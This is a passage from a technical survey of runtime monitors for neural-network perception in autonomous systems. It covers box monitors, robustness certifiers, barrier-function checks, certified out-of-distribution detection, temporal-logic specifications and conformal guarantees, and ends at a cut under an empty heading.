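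### Adversarial inputs near the training data

The lemma guarantees that the monitor accepts every input within Δ of a training input, including adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network err.

Suppose the toy network's last layer computes a steering command $10v_1 - v_2$ from the two monitored neurons, and commands above 0.12 are unsafe. The five training inputs give commands between −0.39 and 0.10, so all are safe. Changing each value of the training input (0.6, 0.2) by 0.05, to (0.55, 0.25), gives the feature vector (0.09, 0.315) and raises the command to 0.585, which is unsafe. The robust monitor has to accept this input, while the plain box rejects it because $v_1 = 0.09$ is above the box's upper bound of 0.04.

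A classifier's monitor that keeps a separate set for each class doesn't necessarily accept every such input. If a small change to an image of a pedestrian makes the network classify it as a car, the monitor checks the vector against the set for cars, but the ranges computed from the original image are in the set for pedestrians. The monitor may then warn, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Cheng's construction assumes that inputs within Δ of the training data are harmless, but it doesn't check the network's output on them. An engineer who chooses Δ to cover changes in lighting therefore needs separate evidence that the output stays acceptable over that range.

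### Proving the last layers safe

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) used a box to prove a property of the network's output. According to the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, such a proof was the original purpose of one of the two box monitors that appeared independently around 2019.

Proving that a camera network never gives an unsafe output is difficult for two reasons. The network may have millions of neurons, and a verifier that allows every possible combination of pixels will find unsafe outputs for images that no camera would ever record. Cheng, Huang and colleagues avoid both problems by starting the proof at a layer close to the output. They record a box $B$ around the training vectors at layer $l$ and ask a verifier whether there is any

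$$v \in B \quad\text{with}\quad f^L \circ \dots \circ f^{l+1}(v) \in S_{\text{risk}}$$

where $S_{\text{risk}}$ is the set of unsafe outputs. If no such vector exists, every vector in the box leads to a safe output. During operation, the monitor checks that each new vector is in the box. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, because the proof assumes a condition that another component guarantees or, here, checks.

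In the toy network, the input (0, 1) gives the vector (0.8, 0.6) and a steering command of 7.4, so the network alone is not safe for every input. But that vector is far outside the box, so the monitor warns. If the proof succeeds for the box, then for every input, either the monitor warns or the command is safe.

With the plain toy box, [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39], the proof fails. The corner (0.04, 0.27) gives a command of 0.13, above the limit of 0.12, although no training input exceeds 0.10. Cheng, Huang and colleagues met the same obstacle in a real network and in some cases also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighboring neurons. In the toy data, $v_2 - v_1$ is always at least 0.26. This gives

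$$10v_1 - v_2 \le 9v_1 - 0.26 \le 0.10$$

and the proof succeeds. The extra limits are cheap to check. A layer of 512 neurons has 511 neighboring pairs, compared with the 130,816 pairs that an octagon would have to track.

Widening the box to reduce false alarms makes the proof harder. Over the robust toy box, the command can reach 0.675. The proof would fail even with more precise bounds, because the input (0.55, 0.25) actually produces an unsafe command of 0.585.

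The proof covers only the later layers. It holds for any vector in the box, however the first layers produced it, so it requires no analysis of those layers. For the same reason, it can't show whether they encoded the image correctly. If they turn a picture of a right-hand bend into a vector typical of a left-hand bend, the vector is probably in the box and the monitor accepts it.

Some properties mention the scene, such as "when the road bends right, the suggested steering is never far left". Nobody can write "the road bends right" as a formula over pixels, so Cheng, Huang and colleagues train a small second network that takes the same layer's output as its input and classifies whether the road bends right. The verifier then checks the property only for vectors that this second network classifies as a right bend.

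The second network's mistakes limit the guarantee. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend but the second network answers no. The proof does not cover those images, so the guarantee holds with probability at most 1 − γ. Because γ is measured over all images, this probability can be high even when the proof leaves out many of the bends. If right-hand bends make up 10% of all images and γ is 2%, the guarantee holds with a probability of at most 98%, but the proof leaves out one in five bends.

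They tested the method on an Audi network that computes the next point a car should drive to and the direction it should face, using images from a stretch of the German A9 highway. They proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, provided the vector stays within its recorded bounds. They couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight in a right-hand bend, and suspect that the network itself is the cause.

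The researchers couldn't state some properties. When they trained a second network to recognize traffic in the neighboring lanes, it did little better than chance. Layers close to the output tend to discard information that the output doesn't need. Starting the proof at an earlier layer might preserve this information, but the verifier would then have to analyze more layers.

### Certificates for single predictions

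A proof can also cover one input at a time, while the system runs. A classifier's prediction for an input $x$ is robust at radius $\varepsilon$ if the classifier makes the same prediction for every input within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. A monitor could accept only predictions that a certifier proves robust. It would reject inputs close to a boundary between classes, whether or not an attacker put them there.

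One fast method uses a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how quickly a function can change. Let $m_j(x)$ be the margin by which the top output exceeds the output for class $j$, and let $L_j$ be a Lipschitz constant for that margin. The certifier checks

$$m_j(x) > L_j \cdot \varepsilon \quad \text{for every other class } j$$

If the inequality holds, no change within the radius can reduce the margin to zero. The certifier computes $L_j$ by multiplying the operator norms of the layers. A layer's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases distances, so the product needs no factor for it.

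The same check works for the toy steering command, where the margin is the command's distance from its limit of 0.12. The operator norm is about 1.00 for the monitored layer and 10.05 for the last layer, so $L \approx 10.05$. The training input (0.9, 0.2) has a command of −0.39 and a margin of 0.51, so its certified radius is about 0.05. The input (0.6, 0.2) has a margin of 0.02 and a certified radius of 0.002.

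A single constant for the whole network is often too pessimistic. Near (0.9, 0.2), the first neuron is off and the command changes at a rate of at most 0.67, not 10.05. A constant calculated for that neighborhood would be tighter, but the certifier would have to recompute it for every input.

The certifier is itself a program and can have bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, demonstrated this on an earlier certifier by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next, which doesn't meaningfully change the network. A bug then caused the certifier to compute constants that were much too small. It reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images of digits were both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial inputs within that radius for 8,682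 of the images it had certified.

A new certifier, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier, comes with a proof that its code certifies only robust answers. The certifier computes the Lipschitz constants once for each network, then takes about 8 milliseconds per prediction regardless of the network's size.

| Collection | Radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Time to compute the constants |
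|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

The radii are small. A perturbation of size 0.141 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each color value by less than one of its 255 steps. The networks also had to be trained for robustness, and the CIFAR-10 network classifies only 57.7% of images correctly.

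A certificate doesn't show that the answer is right. On CIFAR-10, the certifier accepted 46.12% of the images, but only 35.95% of all images were both certified and correctly classified, so 22% of the certified answers were wrong. A certificate also doesn't show that an input is similar to the training data. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, cite an earlier result that the confidence of ReLU networks almost always approaches 100% as an input moves infinitely far from the training data. Confidence can approach 100% only if the margin keeps growing, so the certifier would easily accept a very distant input.

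The 2025 proof also has a gap, which Tobler and colleagues pointed out themselves, because it assumes the network computes with exact real numbers. Actual networks use floating-point numbers and round each result. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) found false certificates for all three networks, though only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search at the radii in the table found none.

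Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors large enough to cause false certificates. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this barely changes the network, but in floating-point arithmetic, the rounding errors grow about a millionfold. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the digits correctly, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

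Murray's replacement requires the margin to exceed $L_j \cdot \varepsilon$ plus a bound on the rounding error anywhere within the radius. It rejected every known false certificate. On five of six networks, the stricter test only slightly reduced the share of images both certified and correct. On the CIFAR-10 network, that share dropped from 35.95% to 16.96%, though using measurements from a more precise run of the network raised it to 27.52%. Computing the constants for that network now takes 19.5 seconds instead of hours. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but the certifier is unverified Python code.

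The global constant is still loose. Attacks showed that at least 33.4% of the CIFAR-10 images are not robust, and the exact-arithmetic check certifies 46.1%. The other 20.5% may be robust images that the certifier is too conservative to certify, or non-robust images that the attacks were too weak to expose.

### Checking a control certificate along the way

Control engineers use a different kind of certificate, called a barrier function, to prove that a whole system stays safe. The function $B$ assigns a number to each state of the system, such as its position and speed. $B$ must be at least zero in every starting state, negative in every unsafe state, and never go from nonnegative to negative while the system runs. If all three conditions hold, the system can't reach an unsafe state.

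Engineers increasingly train a neural network to serve as $B$, and then have to verify that it meets the conditions. Doing so for every possible state quickly becomes impractical. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, verify only the states that the system could reach soon. At each step, their monitor does the following:

1. It observes the current state and uses known limits on the controls to enclose every state the system could reach within a chosen time.
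2. If this region contains an unsafe state, the monitor searches between that state and the current one for a point where $B$ is zero.
3. It checks the barrier conditions around that point and warns if they fail.

A ReLU network is linear while its neurons' on-off pattern stays fixed, so the conditions in the third step become linear inequalities that a computer solves quickly. The monitor then checks neighboring patterns, which differ in one neuron.

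The guarantee holds only if each check looks far enough ahead. Suppose the system needs $h$ seconds to reach safety after a warning, and the monitor observes the state every $\delta$ seconds. A check may take up to $\delta$ to finish, and its result must remain valid for another $\delta$ until the next check is ready. Each check must therefore look ahead by $2\delta + h$. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu prove that, with this lookahead, a positive verdict means the certificate's conditions hold for at least the next $h$ seconds.

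The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another, with a state of three positions and three velocities. A tool that verifies all states at once took 50 seconds on a barrier network with two layers of eight neurons, and timed out after two hours on one with eight layers of sixteen. The monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step for every network, within the 100 milliseconds available. For a network with sixteen layers, which had failed full verification, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when checking 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when checking 20 seconds ahead.

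The largest of these networks has only 256 hidden neurons, and the checks take longer when the system is close to the zero line of $B$, where many patterns meet. The monitor also needs the true state. If a car gets its state from a camera network that misses a pedestrian, the certificate would hold for a scene without that pedestrian. The prediction step also depends on a model of how the system moves, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that model. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) proposes a further monitor that tracks how well such a model predicts the system's behavior.

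### Certified detection of novel inputs

Machine learning researchers have used interval bounds for the opposite purpose to Cheng's, which is to guarantee that a network's confidence stays low near novel inputs. Without such a guarantee, an attacker can alter a novel image until the monitor accepts it. In one test, a CIFAR-10 network trained to give low confidence on unfamiliar images separated images of house numbers from its own classes with an AUROC of 97.6%. After an attack that changed each color value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the AUROC fell to 3.7%.

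*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced a training method called GOOD. For each unfamiliar training image, GOOD uses interval bounds to compute an upper limit on the network's confidence under any allowed change to the image, and trains the network to lower that limit. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, which isn't among the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the trained network's confidence provably stays below 22.7%, where the lowest possible value with ten classes is 10%.

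Training with these bounds lowered the network's confidence on familiar images too, because some of the unfamiliar training images showed familiar classes and the training forced low confidence on all of them. Applying the bound to only the easiest 80% of the unfamiliar images raised the ordinary AUROC against CIFAR-100 images from 70.0% to 85.6%, but lowered the guaranteed AUROC from 54.2% to 42.3%. A guaranteed AUROC uses the worst-case confidence for every novel image, so it can be below 50% for a useful detector. Loose bounds also restrict GOOD to fairly shallow networks. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 90%, and when Meinke and colleagues tried to train it on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

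They solved this problem in 2021 by dividing the work between two networks, in a design called ProoD. A small network estimates the probability $p(i|x)$ that an input is familiar, and only this network needs interval bounds. An ordinary classifier of any size estimates the probability $p(y|x,i)$ of each class $y$. With $K$ classes, the combined probability is

$$p(y|x) = p(y|x,i)\,p(i|x) + \frac{1}{K}\left(1 - p(i|x)\right)$$

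An attacker may push the classifier's probability up to 1, but no further. Within the allowed change, the combined confidence is therefore at most

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{x'} p(i|x') + \frac{1}{K}$$

If there are ten classes and the small network's estimate provably stays below 0.2, the confidence can't exceed 0.28, whatever the classifier does.

ProoD classified 94.99% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, about the same as an ordinary network. The table gives its AUROC for a maximum change of 0.01.

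| Familiar images | Novel images | No attack | Strongest attack found | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 91.5% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| Nine kinds of animals | Flowers | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Nine kinds of animals | Aircraft | 99.8% | 67.9% | 67.4% |

The last two columns are nearly equal, so the interval bounds are almost exact here. They are tight because Meinke and colleagues trained the small network using these bounds, and because it has only five layers plus pooling. A robust monitor may require applying the same bounds to a deep network trained in the usual way, where they can't be expected to be as tight.

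ProoD also fixes the growing confidence of ReLU networks far from the training data. All the weights in the small network's last layer are negative. As an input moves away in a fixed direction, the values feeding into that layer normally grow, so the estimate that the input is familiar falls to zero. The combined confidence then approaches $1/K$.

The guarantee is much weaker once the monitor has a threshold, which it needs in use. Meinke and colleagues found that no method available in 2021, including theirs, could give a useful bound on the miss rate under attack with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. ProoD also needs a collection of unfamiliar images for training, and its bounds apply only around particular novel images.

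It gives no guarantee around familiar images either, so a slightly altered familiar image may trigger a warning. Meinke and colleagues chose this because robustness around familiar images usually reduces accuracy. In the 2020 figures, a network trained with interval bounds around familiar CIFAR-10 images had an accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 90.1% for GOOD, which applies bounds only around novel images.

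Later work removes the need for special training. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) certifies detection within a Euclidean distance of the input for networks of any architecture. Smoothing methods of this kind run the network on many noisy copies of an input. The certificate therefore no longer depends on bounds that loosen from layer to layer, but computing each certificate takes many runs of the network.

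## Checking perception against a written specification

Most of the monitors described so far compare a new input with recorded data. A specification-based monitor instead checks perception outputs against a property written in a formal language, such as "a pedestrian does not vanish from the middle of the road". It warns only when an output violates the property, regardless of how closely the image resembles the training data, and the warning identifies the property that failed. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) favor this kind of check because safety requirements concern objects and how they move, not pixels or neuron values.

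### A detection that must not vanish

Researchers in runtime verification usually write properties in a temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". The example below uses two of these time operators, $\Box$ ("at every frame from now on") and $\bigcirc$ ("at the next frame").

Suppose a detector that finds an object with high confidence, away from the edge of the image, must find it again in each of the next two frames. Let $P(id)$ be the detector's confidence in the object with identity number $id$, let $\mathit{inner}(id)$ mean that the object is away from the edge, and let $D(id)$ mean that the detector reports the object with a confidence above 0.7. The property is then

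$$\Box\,\forall id\,\big(P(id) > 0.8 \wedge \mathit{inner}(id) \Rightarrow \bigcirc D(id) \wedge \bigcirc\bigcirc D(id)\big)$$

The condition about the edge prevents false alarms when an object leaves the camera's view.

In the following invented sequence, a pedestrian stands in the middle of the image for seven frames, and the detector misses them in frames 4 and 5. The last three columns give the verdict at each frame for this property and two variants.

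| Frame | Confidence | Next two frames | Next frame only | Previous frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | holds | holds | no earlier frame |
| 2 | 0.88 | fails | holds | holds |
| 3 | 0.74 | holds | holds | holds |
| 4 | none | holds | holds | holds |
| 5 | none | holds | holds | holds |
| 6 | 0.86 | not yet known | holds | fails |
| 7 | 0.90 | not yet known | not yet known | holds |

At frame 2 the confidence is above 0.8, so frames 3 and 4 must contain the pedestrian. Frame 4 doesn't, so the monitor issues a warning as soon as it receives that frame. At frames 3 to 5 the property holds automatically because its "if" part is false.

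The variant that checks only one frame ahead never warns. Confidence drops to 0.74 at frame 3, before the pedestrian vanishes, which is high enough to satisfy the rule for frame 2 but too low to trigger the rule again.

The last column gives the verdicts for a property that Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) use in *PerceMon* with the same two confidence limits. The property looks backward, requiring that an object the detector reports confidently now was also there in the previous frame. This gives a verdict immediately, but the property fails only at frame 6, when the pedestrian is visible again. At ten frames per second, the warning comes 0.2 seconds later than the forward rule's, and there would be no warning if the detector never found the pedestrian again.

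Both rules can cause false alarms when something blocks the view. A pedestrian who walks behind a parked van breaks the forward rule, and one who steps out from behind it breaks the backward rule.

### Formulas about a changing number of objects

Signal temporal logic (STL), a common choice for control systems, describes numbers that change over time, such as a car's speed. An engineer could define such signals for each detected object, but only for a fixed number of objects, and that number changes constantly in camera images. Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) adds the phrases "for every object in this frame" and "for some object in this frame". Its formulas can refer to an object's class, identity number and confidence. A freeze operator stores the current time or frame number so that a later part of the formula can measure how much time has passed. An extension called spatio-temporal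 quality logic also covers the boxes around objects, including their areas, overlaps and distances.

The program PerceMon monitors formulas in this extended logic frame by frame. It stores only as many frames as the formula needs, and waits for later frames if the formula refers to them. The identity numbers come from a tracker, a program that links detections of the same object across frames. If the tracker gives a pedestrian a new number halfway across the road, the property from the previous example fails even though the detector made no mistake.

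A second property requires each box to overlap the same object's previous box by at least 30% of its area. A box 60 pixels wide can shift sideways by 40 pixels and still pass, while a box 20 pixels wide fails after a shift of 15.

The printed formula for this property doesn't quite express it. It requires the previous frame to contain some object such that, if it is the same object, the boxes overlap. Any different object meets that condition, so the formula holds whenever the previous frame contains another object, however far the box has jumped. Replacing the implication with "and" fixes this, but every new object then violates the revised formula in its first frame. A monitor checks the formula as written, so an error like this can make it miss violations without anyone noticing.

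A monitor's running time is exponential in the number of object variables in the formula, which is the number of objects the formula compares at once. With ten objects per frame, checking that every object has a counterpart in the previous frame may require trying up to 100 pairs, and a formula that relates three objects may require trying 1,000 combinations.

Balakrishnan and colleagues measured the time per frame in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a standard detector and tracker. In one scenario a cyclist crossed a poorly lit road after sunset, and in the other a partly hidden pedestrian stepped into the street.

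| Average number of objects | Consistent detection | Overlapping boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 microseconds | 7.3 microseconds |
| 5 | 14 microseconds | 23 microseconds |
| 10 | 540 microseconds | 630 microseconds |

The number of pairs quadruples when the number of objects rises from five to ten, but the computing time for the first property rose almost fortyfold, so the extra pairs alone don't explain the increase. Even the slowest case uses less than 1% of the time between frames at ten frames per second. The experiments measured only computing time, not how many detector errors these properties catch.

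### Rules taken from the training labels

An engineer can derive some rules from data instead of writing them by hand. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that encloses the training data much as a box monitor does, but uses the labels that people drew around objects instead of feature vectors. The monitor doesn't use the network's internal values, so it works with any detector.

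The monitor divides the image into regions and records, for each class, the regions in which labeled objects appear and the smallest and largest size in each. It can also record movement between regions. In the paper's example, one car has size 2.8 in region 3 and 2.9 in region 6 one frame later, and another goes from 2.7 to 3.0 along the same path. The entry for this path then allows sizes from 2.7 to 2.8, followed by sizes from 2.9 to 3.0. A detected car that goes from 2.8 to 3.2 on this path triggers a size warning, and a car on a path without an entry triggers a location warning. To avoid false alarms near region borders, an engineer can also record the entries that result from shifting each object's center slightly.

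A second check detects changes of class. Ordinary trackers link only detections of the same class, so if the detector starts labeling a car as a van, the tracker reports that a car disappeared and a van appeared. Chen and colleagues instead have the tracker link objects without using their classes, then compare the classes of the linked objects. Because the tracker can confuse neighboring objects, the monitor raises no alarm if any object within a distance δ of the predicted position has the old class.

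If the tracker's error never exceeds δ, an object that keeps its class can't cause a false alarm. Chen and colleagues state that the monitor is also guaranteed to detect class changes, but this fails if another object of the old class is within δ. For example, if one of two neighboring cars changes class to van, the other car satisfies the check.

They tested both ideas on KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes, with 54 regions per image and eleven scenes for building the record. First they planted errors in correct labels:

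| Error | Planted | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | 34 | 27 | 5 |
| Wrong size | 50 | 47 | 6 |
| Lost object | 112 | 109 | 10 |
| Changed class | 180 | 180 | 2 |

They then monitored a real detector on five other scenes and checked every warning by hand. Across the five scenes, the monitor gave 786 warnings, of which 685 (87%) were correct. Of the correct warnings, 486 were for lost objects, 153 were for class changes, and only 46 came from the rules about size and location. They did not count the detector errors that caused no warning, so the share of real errors that the monitor missed is unknown. The average time per frame ranged from 39 to 72 milliseconds across the scenes, but the slowest frame took 155 milliseconds, too long for a camera that delivers ten frames per second. Tracking took most of that time.

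A journal version, *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026), applies the two ideas to public datasets and open-source detectors. It reports that the monitor identified most of the abnormalities.

Checks over time compare the detector's outputs across frames, so they miss errors that repeat in every frame. A pedestrian who is always labeled as a car never changes class, and a ghost object caused by a reflection in a shop window can move as smoothly as a real one. The label rules catch some of these lasting errors. In one KITTI scene, the detector mistook a traffic light for a van, and the monitor raised a warning because no van in the training labels was that small in that part of the image. Both kinds of check miss a ghost of ordinary size in an ordinary place, as well as any object that the detector never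 reports.

### Learning the operational design domain from failures

A specification can also describe the whole system, for instance that the car stays in its lane. A monitor that checked only this property would warn only after the car had left the lane. To warn earlier, engineers can learn which conditions precede a violation. The operational design domain (ODD) is then the set of conditions under which using the network doesn't endanger the system, and the monitor predicts from recent observations whether the system is about to leave the ODD.

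To build the monitor, an engineer runs the system in a simulator under varied conditions, and a program marks the runs that violate the specification. A learning algorithm then fits a monitor that predicts these marks from information available on the road, such as the weather or the car's speed. The engineer runs more simulations to find cases where the monitor's prediction is wrong, adds them to the training data, and repeats the process until few enough errors remain in testing.

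Suppose a lane-keeping network fails only when it rains after dark. A learned operational design domain (ODD) monitor can detect this combination even if the training data contains plenty of rain and night scenes. The monitor treats the system as a black box, with no access to its neurons. But it can only learn failures that the simulator reproduces, and because it is a learned classifier, it also makes errors.

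### States that the camera does not supply

The properties used by PerceMon and by Chen and colleagues describe only what the detector reports. Most safety requirements, such as keeping a minimum distance from every pedestrian, are about the real scene, which the monitor can't measure.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) states this objection formally. Its example is an autonomous plane that must keep a minimum distance from vehicles on the runway. The specification and the risk of violating it depend on the true positions, but the monitor has only the perceived ones, and in general there is no exact translation between the two.

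The monitor uses a hidden Markov model, which describes how a system moves between states that nobody observes directly and how likely each state is to produce each observation. Since the probabilities are uncertain, the model stores a probability interval for each transition, and the monitor reports the highest risk that the intervals allow. Suppose the probability that a vehicle is on the runway is between 1% and 5%, and the camera misses one vehicle in five but never reports one that isn't there. After the camera reports a clear runway, the probability of a vehicle is between 0.2% and 1.0%, and the monitor reports 1.0%.

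If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor would from the same observations. Even the ideal monitor can be wrong about a particular landing, because it has only the sensor data. To learn the intervals, an engineer must specify the possible states and transitions in advance and have recorded runs in which the true states are known.

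### Writing properties with reference images

Embedding temporal logic does not use the physical state. An embedding is a vector that a pretrained network computes from an image, and such networks tend to place similar scenes close together. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* points out that a property like "the gripper is holding the object" normally requires a separate classifier. If engineers later add a property about dropping the object, they may need another classifier.

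With embedding temporal logic, the engineer supplies reference images instead. If $z_t$ is the embedding of the current image and the $z_g$ are the embeddings of the reference images, the basic statement is true when

$$\min_g \lVert z_t - z_g \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Temporal operators combine such statements in the usual way. The difference between ε and the distance measures how much a statement holds or fails by. Logicians call this number robustness, but "margin" is clearer here because it can't be confused with robustness to small changes in an image. An "always" statement takes the smallest margin over time, and an "eventually" statement takes the largest.

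In the published example, the reference images show an empty gripper, and the property is that the gripper always stays empty. Four successive images have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. With ε set to 0.409, the margins are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. The property therefore fails by 0.018 at the fourth image, where the gripper has grasped the object.

This makes the specification depend on resemblance again. Its basic statement compares a nearest-neighbor score with a threshold, as Sun and colleagues do to detect novel images. However, the engineer chooses what the monitor compares the image with, and can require events to happen in a certain order, which a plain novelty score can't express.

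One way to choose ε is to balance the two kinds of error on labeled runs. The other is conformal. For each calibration run, the engineer takes the largest distance among the frames in which the concept was truly present. With $n$ runs and an error level of α, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these values, where

$$k = \lceil (1 - \alpha)(n + 1) \rceil$$

For 40 runs and α = 10%, this is the 37th smallest value. If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, there is at least a 90% probability that the monitor recognizes the concept in every frame of that run where it is present.

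Conformal calibration on familiar images could bound only false alarms. Here the engineer has labeled examples of the condition to be recognized, so calibration bounds how often the monitor fails to recognize it. If the examples show the robot dangerously close to an obstacle, this is a bound on missed hazards. If they show the gripper safely releasing an object, the monitor will rarely overlook a release, but calibration doesn't limit how often it reports one that hasn't happened.

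The first test of the method used a simulated car in a small two-dimensional world, with α = 10%. The conformal threshold raised the share of frames recognized, among those in which the car reached a goal, from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of such reports that were correct from 87% to 79%. With the threshold, 92% of the frames in which the car entered the zone around an obstacle were recognized, but three in ten reports of entry were wrong. The monitor correctly judged whether the car had reached two goals in the right order in every test run.

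On three simulated robot-arm tasks, embedding temporal logic was compared with two novelty scores computed from embeddings. The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of events found with the share of reports that are correct. Embedding temporal logic averaged 0.817 with the balanced threshold, and the better novelty score averaged 0.790. With the conformal threshold, which provides the method's guarantee, embedding temporal logic averaged 0.789 and no longer had a lead.

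The last test used five recordings of real robots. The method had an average F1 score of 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model that answered questions about each frame. Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. Embedding temporal logic got the order of the steps right in four of the five recordings. It failed on the other, in which different steps had similar embeddings, since no threshold can separate two events that the encoder maps to the same point.

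Zheng and colleagues propose turning the camera image into an explicit description of objects and their relations, which an engineer can read and a program can check. They concede that errors in perception carry over into the description, so they want the perception software to attach its uncertainty to each entry and to report "unknown" when the evidence is too weak.

### Bounding how well a formula holds

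Another approach keeps the physical state and bounds the error in estimating it. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to future states. A network predicts the next part of the system's path, and the monitor computes the formula's margin $\hat\rho$ on that prediction. The true margin $\rho$ is unknown until later.

On each calibration run, the engineer computes the overestimate $\hat\rho - \rho$. Sorting these values gives a bound $C$ such that

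$$P(\hat\rho - \rho \le C) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The monitor accepts the situation when $\hat\rho > C$, since the true margin is then positive unless $\hat\rho$ overestimates it by more than $C$. When the specification changes, the engineer recomputes $C$ but doesn't need to retrain the predictor.

In the first test, a simulated F-16 had to stay above 750 meters for the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 5%, $C$ is the 5,397th smallest overestimate. The bound held in 96 of 100 test flights, and every flight the monitor accepted met the specification.

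An indirect version first bounds the error of every predicted state and then computes the worst margin within those bounds. It shows which part of a formula is at risk, but it must divide δ among all the time steps. With 200 steps, each gets 0.025%, and a finite bound requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the direct version. Lindemann and colleagues had only 200 calibration runs for each of two lane-keeping controllers in CARLA, so they used the direct version there. For the property that the car stays close to the center of its lane, the bound held in 95 of 100 test runs for each controller.

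The guarantee is that at most 5% of all runs are accepted by the monitor and then violate the specification. If only 1% of runs violate it, a monitor could accept every violating run and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also requires operating conditions to resemble those during calibration, a requirement that *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) addresses. The method assumes that the monitor has access to every state up to the present, so it covers uncertainty about where a pedestrian will go, but not about whether the camera network has detected the pedestrian.

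Hoxha and colleagues remove that last assumption. Their monitor estimates margins from images and subtracts a conformal error bound, and it needs the true state only for training and calibration. One calibration can cover a family of formulas. A formula's margin is computed by taking minimums and maximums of simpler margins, so if no simple margin is overestimated by more than $q$, the formula's margin isn't either.

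A rolling monitor estimates the current distances and speeds in each frame, then combines these estimates over time. Its bound has to cover the worst error in the whole window, so the bound grows with the length of the window. A semantic-basis monitor avoids this growth by directly estimating quantities such as the smallest clearance over the last 16 steps, but these are harder to learn.

In a simulated crossing with a robot and three pedestrians, the rolling monitor's error bound for the space ahead was 0.21 over one step, compared with 0.33 for the semantic-basis monitor. Over 16 steps, the bound was 2.25 for the rolling monitor and 0.56 for the semantic-basis monitor. The space ahead was always safe, but over 16 steps the rolling monitor could certify this only 60.0% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the semantic-basis monitor.

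The researchers also ran the monitor on 567 test scenarios from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. They gave it overhead views rendered from the dataset, not pictures from a car's camera, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when a pedestrian is hard to see. The error bounds were meant to hold at least 90% of the time, and they did for every specification.

One of the safety rules was satisfied in 96% of the time steps. The semantic-basis monitor certified 85.0% of all steps as safe, and 98.5% of these certificates were correct. But it certified 31.9% of the unsafe steps. In a thousand steps, it would wrongly certify about 13 of the 40 unsafe ones, well within the 100 overestimates that a 90% guarantee permits.

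When a learned network estimates the values of the simple statements in a formula, the verdict still follows logically from those estimates. Calibration limits how often the estimates are too optimistic, on average over situations like those in the calibration data. The monitor doesn't check properties that nobody wrote down, and Cheng and colleagues note that formal specifications are usually incomplete.

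Hoxha and colleagues also calibrated their monitors for a stronger guarantee, that the bound holds throughout a scenario with 90% probability. With this calibration, none of the certificates in the tests was wrong. The semantic-basis monitor certified 52.0% of the steps for the rule above, down from 85.0%. For a combination of three rules that was satisfied in 34% of the steps, it certified 0.0% of the steps after rounding.

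## What each kind of guarantee promises

The two communities disagree most openly about guarantees. In 2018, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka wrote that their pattern monitor gives a "sure guarantee", whereas statistical machine learning can at best give an "almost-sure" one. An almost-sure event has probability one but could still fail to happen. For example, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 almost surely isn't exactly 0.5. Cheng and his colleagues argued that a sure guarantee makes a monitor easier to certify, because test data for autonomous driving will very likely differ from what cars meet on the road, which makes any claim about probabilities hard to defend.

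### What is sure about a warning

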